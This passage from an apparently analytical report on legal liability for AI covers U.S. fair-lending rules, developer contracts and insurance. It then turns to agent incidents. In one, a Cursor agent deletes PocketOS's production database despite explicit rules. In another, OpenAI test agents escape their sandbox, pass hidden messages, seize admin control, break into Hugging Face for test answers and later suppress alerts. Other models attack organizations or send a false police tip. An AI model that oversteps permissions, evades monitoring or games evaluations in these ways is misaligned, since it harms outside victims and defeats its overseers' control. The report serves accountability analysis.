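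The two sides also disagree about what disparate impact does in practice. The CFPB fears that lenders will consider race or sex to balance their results, and that the burden on AI developers will discourage models that could extend credit to more people. Opponents say that people need the effects test most in automated lending, because it is so hard to prove that anyone intended what a model does. The CFPB responds that the intentional use of proxies remains illegal and that any remaining gap is Congress's choice. The ban on intentional proxies does not help a woman whose score a model lowered because of the store where she shops, if no one at the lender knew that the store was a proxy for her sex.

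### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs, including SolasAI, which sells software for finding discrimination in models, sued the CFPB in Washington on May 27 (NFHA, 2026). They argue that the CFPB cannot remove disparate impact liability by regulation because the statute itself provides for it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and Judge Beryl Howell set a schedule of written arguments lasting several months. The rule applies in the meantime.

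On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They also challenge the CFPB's new limits on credit programs for disadvantaged groups and its narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit.

Courts don't have to accept the CFPB's interpretation, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency that enforces it. The ruling makes the CFPB's rule easier to challenge, but it would have done the same to the old effects test.

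### The claims that remain

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages and rentals, and Title VII still allows them from job applicants and employees. A bank could therefore face such a claim over its mortgage model but, under the new Regulation B, not over its car loans.

State laws fill some of the gap. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules that prohibit practices with an unjustified disparate impact in employment, housing, lending and other areas, even if nobody intended it. The rules expressly cover automated tools. Massachusetts used its own consumer protection law against Earnest, but the attorney general also relied on the federal credit law, and the new federal rule weakens that part of her theory.

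One anonymous commenter told the CFPB that banks were unlikely to change their compliance programs much because of these laws. Lenders asked the agency to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race or sex to test their models. The CFPB declined to add this to the regulation and said it had no authority to advise lenders on other laws. A cautious lender will probably keep testing, but a lender that operates only in states without such laws has less reason to.

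State laws that impose disparate impact liability may not last either. In Executive Order 14281, Trump also told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides them.

### Texas and Colorado

Texas and Colorado have both passed laws about discrimination by AI. Only Colorado tried to make companies guard against effects they did not intend, and it later dropped the attempt.

| | Texas | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's 2026 act |
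|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | Never applied | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duty | Not to develop or deploy AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI | Documents, notices, explanations and human review |
| Unintended discrimination | Not enough by itself to prove intent | Covered if reasonably foreseeable | Left to other discrimination laws |

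Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before he can sue. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one that it could not. Because a program has no legal intent, the attorney general would have to prove what a person at the company intended. The law would therefore almost never cover a strategy that nobody at the company intended, no matter how carelessly the company had tested the system. Applicants in Texas can still rely on federal employment and housing law.

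Colorado's 2024 act was close to a negligence rule for developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, and x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports. Colorado's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the original act over the summer, before the new law was due to take effect, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that x.AI's suit could still delay the replacement.

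The summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes the protections that remain. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of a scoring model it bought. The developer must have told the bank what the model is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it is known to fail. The bank must tell applicants that it uses the model, and must explain the model's role to her within 30 days. She can correct wrong information about herself and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. These steps could fix an individual mistake, but they would not let her see whether the model rejects women more often than men.

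The new law gives her no right to sue, but if she sues under an existing discrimination law, the new law determines how the court divides the fault. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, each company is responsible in proportion to its share of the fault. If her loss is $100,000 and the developer is 30 percent at fault, the developer is responsible for $30,000. The developer is liable only if the bank used the model in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to by contract.

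That limit protects a developer whose customer misuses its product, but it fits AI agents less well. In the furniture shop example, a general-purpose agent starts scoring customers' creditworthiness without being told to. The developer would argue that it never marketed the agent for credit decisions. The customers could answer that the shop used the agent as advertised, to handle a backlog of requests, and that the agent started the scoring on its own. The result may depend on whether a court looks at the task the shop assigned or at what the agent did to complete it.

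### An Apple Card complaint today

The lender in the earlier example gives a much lower credit limit to anyone with fewer than five accounts in their own name, which puts most wives at a disadvantage. Suppose that people with few accounts repay as reliably as others, that nobody at the lender has noticed, and that a wife complains about her limit.

Under the CFPB's current rule, she has no claim unless the lender chose the threshold to disadvantage women. Investigators could look for emails or design documents showing that purpose, but this example assumes there are none. A statistical study like New York's might support a case of intentional discrimination, but an unexplained gap between men and women would no longer violate the rule by itself. She would also have no right to the lender's reasons, because it approved her application.

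She could sue and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading of the statute. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a lender that relies in good faith on an official regulation, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. If the lender set her limit after July 21, 2026, it could argue that it owes her no damages, even if the judge agrees with her that the law covers unintended effects.

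New York's law is more favorable to her. The state's Human Rights Law forbids sex discrimination in credit terms as well as in approvals, and New York's financial regulator maintains that a disparate impact can be unlawful. Lenders may distinguish between applicants based on objective differences in creditworthiness that are supported by the facts, including credit history. The lender would therefore have to show that the number of accounts predicts repayment, and in this example the number of accounts does not.

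Goldman Sachs would probably win again in New York on the 2021 findings, because the Department accepted its credit variables as lawful. The state's law would help more against a lender whose criteria did not predict default, if someone obtained the data to show this.

That may be harder with the Apple Card. In January 2026, JPMorgan Chase agreed to take over the card from Goldman, and the companies expected the transfer to take about two years. Chase, unlike Goldman, has a national charter, and federal law largely reserves the inspection of national banks to federal regulators. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2009 that state attorneys general can still sue national banks under state law, but New York's would have to obtain Chase's lending data through the courts.

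## How companies pass the cost on through contracts and insurance

Workday and SafeRent told judges that their customers had made the decisions. AI developers take much the same position in the contracts that customers must accept before using a model. These contracts largely determine how the companies behind an AI system split a loss, whichever of them the victim sues. Insurers then decide how much of that loss they will cover.

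### The developers' terms

The two most important kinds of clause are liability caps and indemnities. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to pay if an outsider sues the other party. For example, a delivery firm might cap its liability for ruining a bakery's cake at $100, but promise to indemnify the bakery if the firm's driver hits a cyclist who then sues the bakery.

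Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use its models or build products on them. The table compares them with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers. OpenAI's current version, dated January 1, 2026, keeps the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms.

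| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None; the service and its outputs come "as is" | The service will broadly match its documentation |
| Cap on either side's liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with some exceptions |
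| Outsiders' claims the developer covers | Intellectual property claims over paid use and outputs | Intellectual property claims over the service and outputs |
| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Claims over its inputs, or over use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Claims over its content, its own applications, or use that breaks the agreement |

A travel agency that pays Anthropic $6,000 a year might build a booking agent on Claude. To save on fees, the agent cancels a block of hotel rooms, which costs the agency $80,000 in replacement rooms and lost profits. Anthropic's terms exclude liability for both kinds of loss, even if they were foreseeable and Anthropic was negligent. For any other loss, the agency could recover at most $6,000.

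The caps do not apply to the indemnities, so a customer can owe far more than it could recover. If the hotel sued OpenAI over an application the agency built, the agency would have to cover the whole claim. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but its phrase "related to" a customer's inputs is broad, since nearly everything an agent does follows from some prompt.

ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) confirms that OpenAI still lifts its cap for gross negligence and willful misconduct. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, but they limit liability only as far as the law allows. For customers outside Europe, California law governs Anthropic's terms, and it does not let a company limit its liability for harm it causes on purpose. The caps therefore matter most for unintended harm caused by ordinary carelessness.

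The developers offer customers more protection on copyright. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had promised to protect paying customers against intellectual property claims, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. A customer can't check what a developer trained its model on, so it makes sense for the developer to carry that risk. The same reasoning would apply to dangerous behavior that a model learned in training, but neither developer's standard terms include an indemnity for that.

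OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) limit even the copyright promise. It does not apply if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored OpenAI's safety features, or modified the output. It also excludes services that OpenAI is still testing.

Those terms also explicitly cover agents, including Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Users are responsible for the actions agents take "on your behalf", and must set limits and review what the agents do. It is unclear whether an unintended strategy counts as acting on the user's behalf. If a Dot wrote an attack like the one on Scott Shambaugh, OpenAI could argue that the Dot was still working on the user's task, and the user could reply that nobody had asked for the post.

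Both developers also send disputes with business customers to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. Arbitration usually produces no public precedent, which may be one reason courts have decided so few cases between AI companies and their customers.

### Why a stranger is not bound, but can still lose

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Someone injured by an agent can sue the developer for the full loss, even if the developer's customer accepted a cap of $6,000. An indemnity doesn't take away that right either, because it only determines who reimburses whom.

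The contract can still affect what the victim receives. If the victim wins $200,000 from the developer, the developer pays and then tries to collect from its customer under the indemnity. If the customer is bankrupt, the developer bears the loss. But if only the customer is legally at fault, the victim has to collect from the customer, which can probably recover no more than a year's fees from the developer. If the customer has $20,000 left, the victim gets about that much. It is also often uncertain which company is at fault. The law has no clear answer when an agent breaks into an outside company, as Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*

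### Who bore the loss at PocketOS

The deletion of PocketOS's database shows how a loss moves along such a chain. The company's founder described it the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). On Friday, April 24, 2026, the Cursor agent was doing routine work in a test version of the company's system when it ran into a problem with its login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. The agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.

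PocketOS had given the agent written rules against running destructive commands unless someone requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* points out that an explanation a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted. But Railway, the cloud host, agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

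The car rental firms that used PocketOS were harmed first. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

On Sunday, he announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Railway had kept separate disaster backups offsite, so the permanent loss was much smaller than it first appeared. PocketOS and its customers bore the cost of the outage and the manual work, and Railway bore the cost of the recovery. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but no lawsuit or compensation has become public.

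If the data had been lost for good, PocketOS would have had trouble recovering much in damages. It used Anthropic's model through Cursor, so its contract was probably with Cursor's maker. A claim against Anthropic would then have to be for negligence or a defective product, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in such cases. The rental firms had a contract only with PocketOS, so they would have faced the same problem in claims against Cursor, Anthropic and Railway.

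Liability caps in each contract would leave most of such a loss with the customers at the end of the chain. For example, 20 rental firms might each lose $10,000, for a total of $200,000. Each firm pays the same software company $300 a month, and the software company pays $200 a month for its coding agent. If every contract caps liability at 12 months' fees and has no other exclusions, each firm can recover $3,600, or $72,000 for all 20. The software company can recover $2,400 from the agent's maker. The firms then bear $128,000 of the loss, the software company $69,600, and the agent's maker $2,400.

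The arguments about fault are more evenly balanced. Crane blamed Cursor as well as Railway, because Cursor had advertised protections against destructive actions. He also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or environments. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and after the incident the company extended this to deletions made through the route the agent had used. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* read Railway's explanation as a partial admission of fault.

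Cooper instead called the agent a "rogue customer AI" with a token that gave it full permissions. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, objects to such language and argues that responsibility should fall on the people who wrote an agent's instructions and gave it authority. PocketOS carries a real share of responsibility by that test, because it left a powerful token where the agent could find it. But the test leaves out Anthropic and Cursor, whose agent ignored an explicit rule, a weakness PocketOS could not have fixed.

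### What insurers cover

A business that cannot pass a loss to its suppliers may try to pass it to an insurer. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that conventional policies were not designed for AI agents and that disputes may already be forming. One difficulty is that many older policies don't mention AI, so the insurer may have taken on the risk without pricing it.

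A general liability policy covers a business that accidentally injures someone or damages their property. Standard American policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property, so they would not normally cover a deleted database. They also exclude harm that the insured business expected or intended. That exclusion should not usually apply to harm from an AI agent's unintended strategy, because it depends on what the business intended, and the agent is not the insured.

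Cyber insurance is better suited to lost data, but it often covers a loss only if there was a security failure or unauthorized access. In a case like PocketOS's, the insurer could argue that the policyholder had let the agent into its systems and that the token was valid. The policyholder could answer that nobody had authorized the agent to use that token or delete anything. Professional liability insurance, which covers clients' financial losses from faulty services, might pay the rental firms' claims if the policy did not exclude AI.

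In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. It could allow an insurer to refuse a claim in which AI played only a small part.

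Other insurers sell specialist cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from faulty chatbots through a company called Armilla. This kind of insurance works best when both sides can measure how well a system performs. A policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. A policy is harder to write for an agent that completes thousands of tasks correctly and then deletes a database.

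Insurers have little claims history for AI agents, and a developer can change a model's behavior with an update mid-policy. The risk also depends on what each customer lets the agent access. Insurers worry most that many customers rely on the same few models and could suffer losses at the same time.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, usually between 80 and 120, and can plan to pay around $10 million. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance per year that a flaw in it causes a $100,000 loss at every one of them. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but in most years the insurer pays nothing and in a bad year it owes $1 billion. It would have to hold far more capital, charge much more or limit what it covers.

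### Auditors and the limits of delegation

Neither a contract nor an insurance policy removes a company's duties to its regulator. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, says that audit firms remain accountable for their audits when they use AI. If a firm's AI tool skipped a batch of a client's leases and so led the firm to approve misleading accounts, the firm could not defend itself to the regulator by blaming the tool or its developer.

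The audit firm could still try to recover money from the developer, but terms like Anthropic's would cap the claim at a year's fees and make the firm responsible for checking the output. These terms give audit firms a strong reason to check, and they suit a profession whose job is to check other people's work. They work less well if the AI tool reads more documents than the firm's staff could review.

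### Should contracts decide who pays?

The best argument for letting contracts divide the losses is that customers often know and control the risk better than the developer. A developer cannot easily tell whether an agent is working on a hobby website or a hospital's records. If it had to cover every loss in full, it would have to charge the hobbyist for the hospital's risk or refuse to serve the hospital. If the contract caps the developer's liability, the price stays low, and the hospital can restrict the agent's access, keep separate backups and buy insurance.

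That argument assumes that customers can bargain and that insurance is available. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap, but a small company usually has to accept the standard terms, which Anthropic can change on 30 days' notice. The customer also cannot inspect how the developer trained the model. If the developer owes at most a year's fees for a failure, it has less financial reason to prevent expensive ones, although it still risks losing customers.

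The PocketOS case offers some support for relying on that commercial pressure, because Railway recovered the data and changed its product within days, without a lawsuit. But Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by then, and a company that attracted less attention might have waited longer for help. The Heinemeier Hanssons also got a quick review of their credit limits after their complaint spread online.

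Contract seems a reasonable way to divide losses between companies that can negotiate, insure themselves and control how they use an agent, but it is a poor way to decide what happens to the rental firms' drivers or to Scott Shambaugh, who had no say in the price, the liability cap or the agent's permissions. Proposals to protect people like them include compulsory insurance and joint liability, which would let a victim collect the whole loss from any responsible company.

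## AI agents that broke into other organizations in 2026, and the official response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Hugging Face had no part in the test and had not agreed to bear any of its risks, so the liability caps and indemnities in OpenAI's customer contracts do not determine who should pay.

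### The test and what the agents did instead

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found ways to exchange messages, got onto the internet and looked for the answers in other companies' systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

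The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they had inferred from a public description of the test that the grading would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

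Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead. Others refused to take part. According to a complaint quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the evaluation group METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research and found that the agents did not try to notify humans.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff had several chances to stop the agents.

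| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 to 26 | Began leaving messages in a shared internal system, then reached the internet | Around the end of this period, one team saw an agent using the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26 to 27 | Took administrator control of the shared system | After a monitoring alert, responders traced the activity to the test; on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required |
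| July 4 to 7 | Overloaded the shared system until it failed | Found the takeover, took the system offline, made repairs and resumed testing |
| July 8 to 13 | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice the break-in |
| July 16 to 17 | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Read Hugging Face's announcement of an attack and asked whether OpenAI's data was affected |
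| July 19 to 21 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated a new alert, compared evidence with Hugging Face and announced OpenAI's role |

The decision on June 27 is probably the most damaging fact for OpenAI. The responders knew agents were using the shared system to pass messages and move through the network, but the test continued. Two weeks later, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

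OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not understand its importance. This may explain the mistake, but it is a weak defense to a negligence claim, because civil courts usually treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge. OpenAI's better argument is that it responded in July. It closed the weakness it had found and reported it to the software's maker, and the agents then found a different weakness that nobody knew about. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have restarted the test after two days.

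### Which safeguards were missing

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. It had a good reason, because testers learn little about how dangerous a model could be if it refuses to attempt the task. But removing the filters made strong containment and close supervision more important, and OpenAI had weaker supervision in this test than in much of its other work.

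OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents for signs of misbehavior. It did not run those monitors on this test, although they would not have reduced the models' abilities. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company thus comes close to conceding that the lack of monitoring was a cause of the break-in. But OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so the version available in July might have done worse.

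The commercial version of ChatGPT also comes with instructions and controls that the test left out. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that these could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym.

American judges sometimes assess negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that pausing the test for a week would have cost OpenAI $200,000 and that a break-in would cost outsiders $10 million. A pause would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was above 2 percent. After June 27, OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that the risk was negligible. Running monitors it already owned would have cost less than a pause.

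### Who was harmed, and what OpenAI accepted

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI (2026) reported in a July update that the agents had used four accounts on other online services without the owners' permission. The agents could also read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

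Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Hugging Face told OpenAI of its agents' role. But OpenAI's technical report says that the company's own alert on July 19 led it to contact Hugging Face, and that the two companies then matched their evidence.

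OpenAI has accepted that the incident "should never have occurred". In a blog post on August 26, it conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have". The blog post comes closer to admitting negligence, and Hugging Face could quote it in court. Hugging Face generally could not use OpenAI's later safety improvements as proof of fault, because American courts exclude such evidence to avoid discouraging companies from fixing problems.

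Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published the technical report and gave Hugging Face access to its program for cybersecurity defenders.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the other incidents

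Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Meta made a similar disclosure about its models, according to Axios. In each case the developer was testing the model, so there was no customer to share the blame. The developer had chosen the task, the safeguards and the test environment.

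Anthropic later disclosed that its models had also sent a false tip to police. A false tip can lead officers to question or arrest an innocent person. Hacking law may not apply, because a model can send a tip without breaking into anything. Laws against false police reports generally require the person making the report to know it is false. Someone harmed by an AI's false tip would therefore probably have to show that the developer had been careless, for example by giving a model under test a working email account.

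California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The agents' earlier targets include the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and a service that distributes software for the programming language Ruby. According to the state, OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

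### What was foreseeable, and when

California says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's technical report instead describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments.

Both descriptions can be accurate because one is more detailed than the other. Nobody could have predicted which company the agents would attack, or that they would do it to get answers they already had. But developers had known for a decade that models cheat to raise their scores. OpenAI's blog post illustrates the problem with a boat-racing game like the one California legislators cited in 2025. The agents' test also rewarded them for breaking into software, so it was not very surprising that they broke into the wrong software.

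Before May 2026, OpenAI could describe an escape as a theoretical risk. By the end of June, its staff knew that agents in this test were using an internal system to pass messages and move through the network, and on July 5 they found that agents had taken over that system. Staff may still not have known that outsiders were in danger. Agents had used other people's exposed login details for Hugging Face in May, but OpenAI's account does not establish that any employee saw this at the time.

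A court judges care by what a reasonable company would have known when it acted, so the disclosures raise the standard for everyone who tests such models later. A developer that ran a similar test in September, with no monitoring and a possible route to the internet, could hardly argue that an attack on outsiders was unforeseeable. That argument would be even harder for OpenAI to make, because it reported in October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

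### Hacking law and the missing intent

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Parts of the Act punish damage the hacker did not intend, but the access must still be intentional. A victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can sue under the Act, but must also prove that the access was intentional.

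With a human hacker, it is obvious whose intent counts. At OpenAI, it is not.

The agents' reasoning looks most like intent. If an employee had written that an attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried it out for the company's benefit, a prosecutor could have charged the employee and perhaps the company. But software cannot commit a crime, and no settled rule treats its reasoning as the state of mind of the company that runs it. Gervais and Nay propose letting courts use an AI system's behavior as evidence of intent, and Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume the system intended the foreseeable results of its actions, but neither proposal is law.

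The employees who set up the test intended an attack, but only on practice targets that the agents had permission to attack. Tort law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, so a man who throws a stone at one person and hits someone else is liable as if he had aimed at the person he hit. Unlike him, the employees did not mean to wrong anyone.

The on-call staff who let the test continue are a third possibility. Intent in law includes knowing that a result is practically certain, so they would have had to know that the agents would almost certainly enter an outsider's computer. What they knew on June 27 suggests carelessness, or recklessness if they understood the danger to outsiders and ignored it. It is also hard to combine what different employees knew into a single intent, because courts usually look for at least one person who had that intent.

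Plaintiffs also cannot sue under the Act over negligent software design. Hugging Face's best argument is that OpenAI carelessly designed and supervised a test, so it would do better to sue for ordinary negligence. OpenAI would reply that most of the loss was purely financial, a kind of loss courts are reluctant to compensate. Trespass to personal property, an older tort that courts have applied to computers, also requires an intentional act.

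The intent requirement is sensible because without it, a hospital could be guilty of hacking if its faulty backup program connected to a neighbor's server. But Congress had human hackers in mind, who rarely break into 41 servers by accident, so the requirement fits poorly when an AI agent does so without anyone intending it.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at a Senate hearing on September 30 that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws in some cases because that standard was written for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He pointed to state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices as alternatives, and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, announced a bill to make developers liable for reckless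 design.

### Does anyone have to answer?

The law professor Gabriel Weil is more pessimistic about existing law. He warns that no one may be liable for such acts if everyone involved was careful, because an AI agent is not a legal person and the victim has to find a human or a company that was at fault.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes the contrary view that a company answers for its tools. This fits the law he enforces, because the FTC does not have to prove that anyone meant to cause an injury. It judges unfair practices by the same test that the CFPB applied to Apple's lost disputes, so it does not have to decide whether the AI agent or the company intended the harm.

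Ferguson's principle is incomplete, though, as a general statement of tort law. Like California's ban on blaming the AI, it rules out the excuse that an agent acted on its own, but it does not settle whether a careful company is liable.

Weil's gap is therefore real, but OpenAI's case is a poor example of it. An OpenAI team had seen agents break the rules in May, responders had traced suspicious activity to the test in June, and the company had not used its existing monitors. A negligence claim could succeed on those facts if the court allowed recovery for that type of loss. A much clearer example would be a developer that isolated and monitored its agents well, had no earlier warning, and still failed to stop them.

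### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI by the end of September, but a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), did so in San Francisco on September 29. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Wired that LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

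LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" someone or something else to access it. The word "causes" makes this law fit AI agents better than the federal law does, because the company need not have broken in itself, though it must still have acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. Even if LASST proves this, OpenAI can argue that it does not show the company knew the agents were entering Hugging Face's computers.

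The complaint also invokes AB 316, the California law that bars a company from defending itself by saying that its AI acted autonomously. That should stop OpenAI from treating the agents as independent hackers. But LASST still has to prove knowledge, and AB 316 doesn't help with that because it only removes a defense.

Another difficulty is that the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. The group says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident instead of doing other work. In 2023, the California Supreme Court allowed an organization to sue over staff time spent responding to an unlawful business practice, as long as that time was not spent on the lawsuit itself. LASST may therefore have the right to sue, though OpenAI can argue that AB 316 applies only when the AI is alleged to have harmed the plaintiff.

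LASST is seeking court orders, not damages. One would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" causing its agents to access other people's computers without authorization. Read literally, this order would not forbid an attack that nobody at OpenAI knew about. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### California's lawsuit

The state largely avoids the question of intent in its case. Attorney General Rob Bonta sent OpenAI a subpoena on September 30, and the state alleges that the company responded with mostly public information and redacted documents. Bonta sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices.

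The claim about misleading the public depends on what OpenAI said and knew, not on what the agents were trying to do. If the company told the public that its tests were well contained while its staff were dealing with escapes, the state could win this claim without proving that anyone hacked Hugging Face.

The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal action against conduct, such as blocking a road or polluting a river, that interferes with rights the community shares. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI could reply that a break-in at one company is a private wrong, but that reply is less persuasive because OpenAI warned dozens of other organizations.

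California is asking the court to stop the conduct, make the defendants give up any profits from it, and impose a $2,500 penalty for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the amount per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted every user it found OpenAI had misled, a million users would bring the total to $5 billion.

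OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That response may help OpenAI argue that it took as much care as its competitors, but it weakens the argument that the attack was unforeseeable, because it means OpenAI knew about the problem. Common practice is also not a complete defense. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most tugs did not carry them.

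### Other states and the federal government

Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). It also belonged to a coalition demanding answers from the company, made up of 15 states according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That document says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but the model escaped from a test and OpenAI never sold it. American product liability mainly covers products that a business has sold or otherwise distributed, so it may not cover this model, which did most of the damage.

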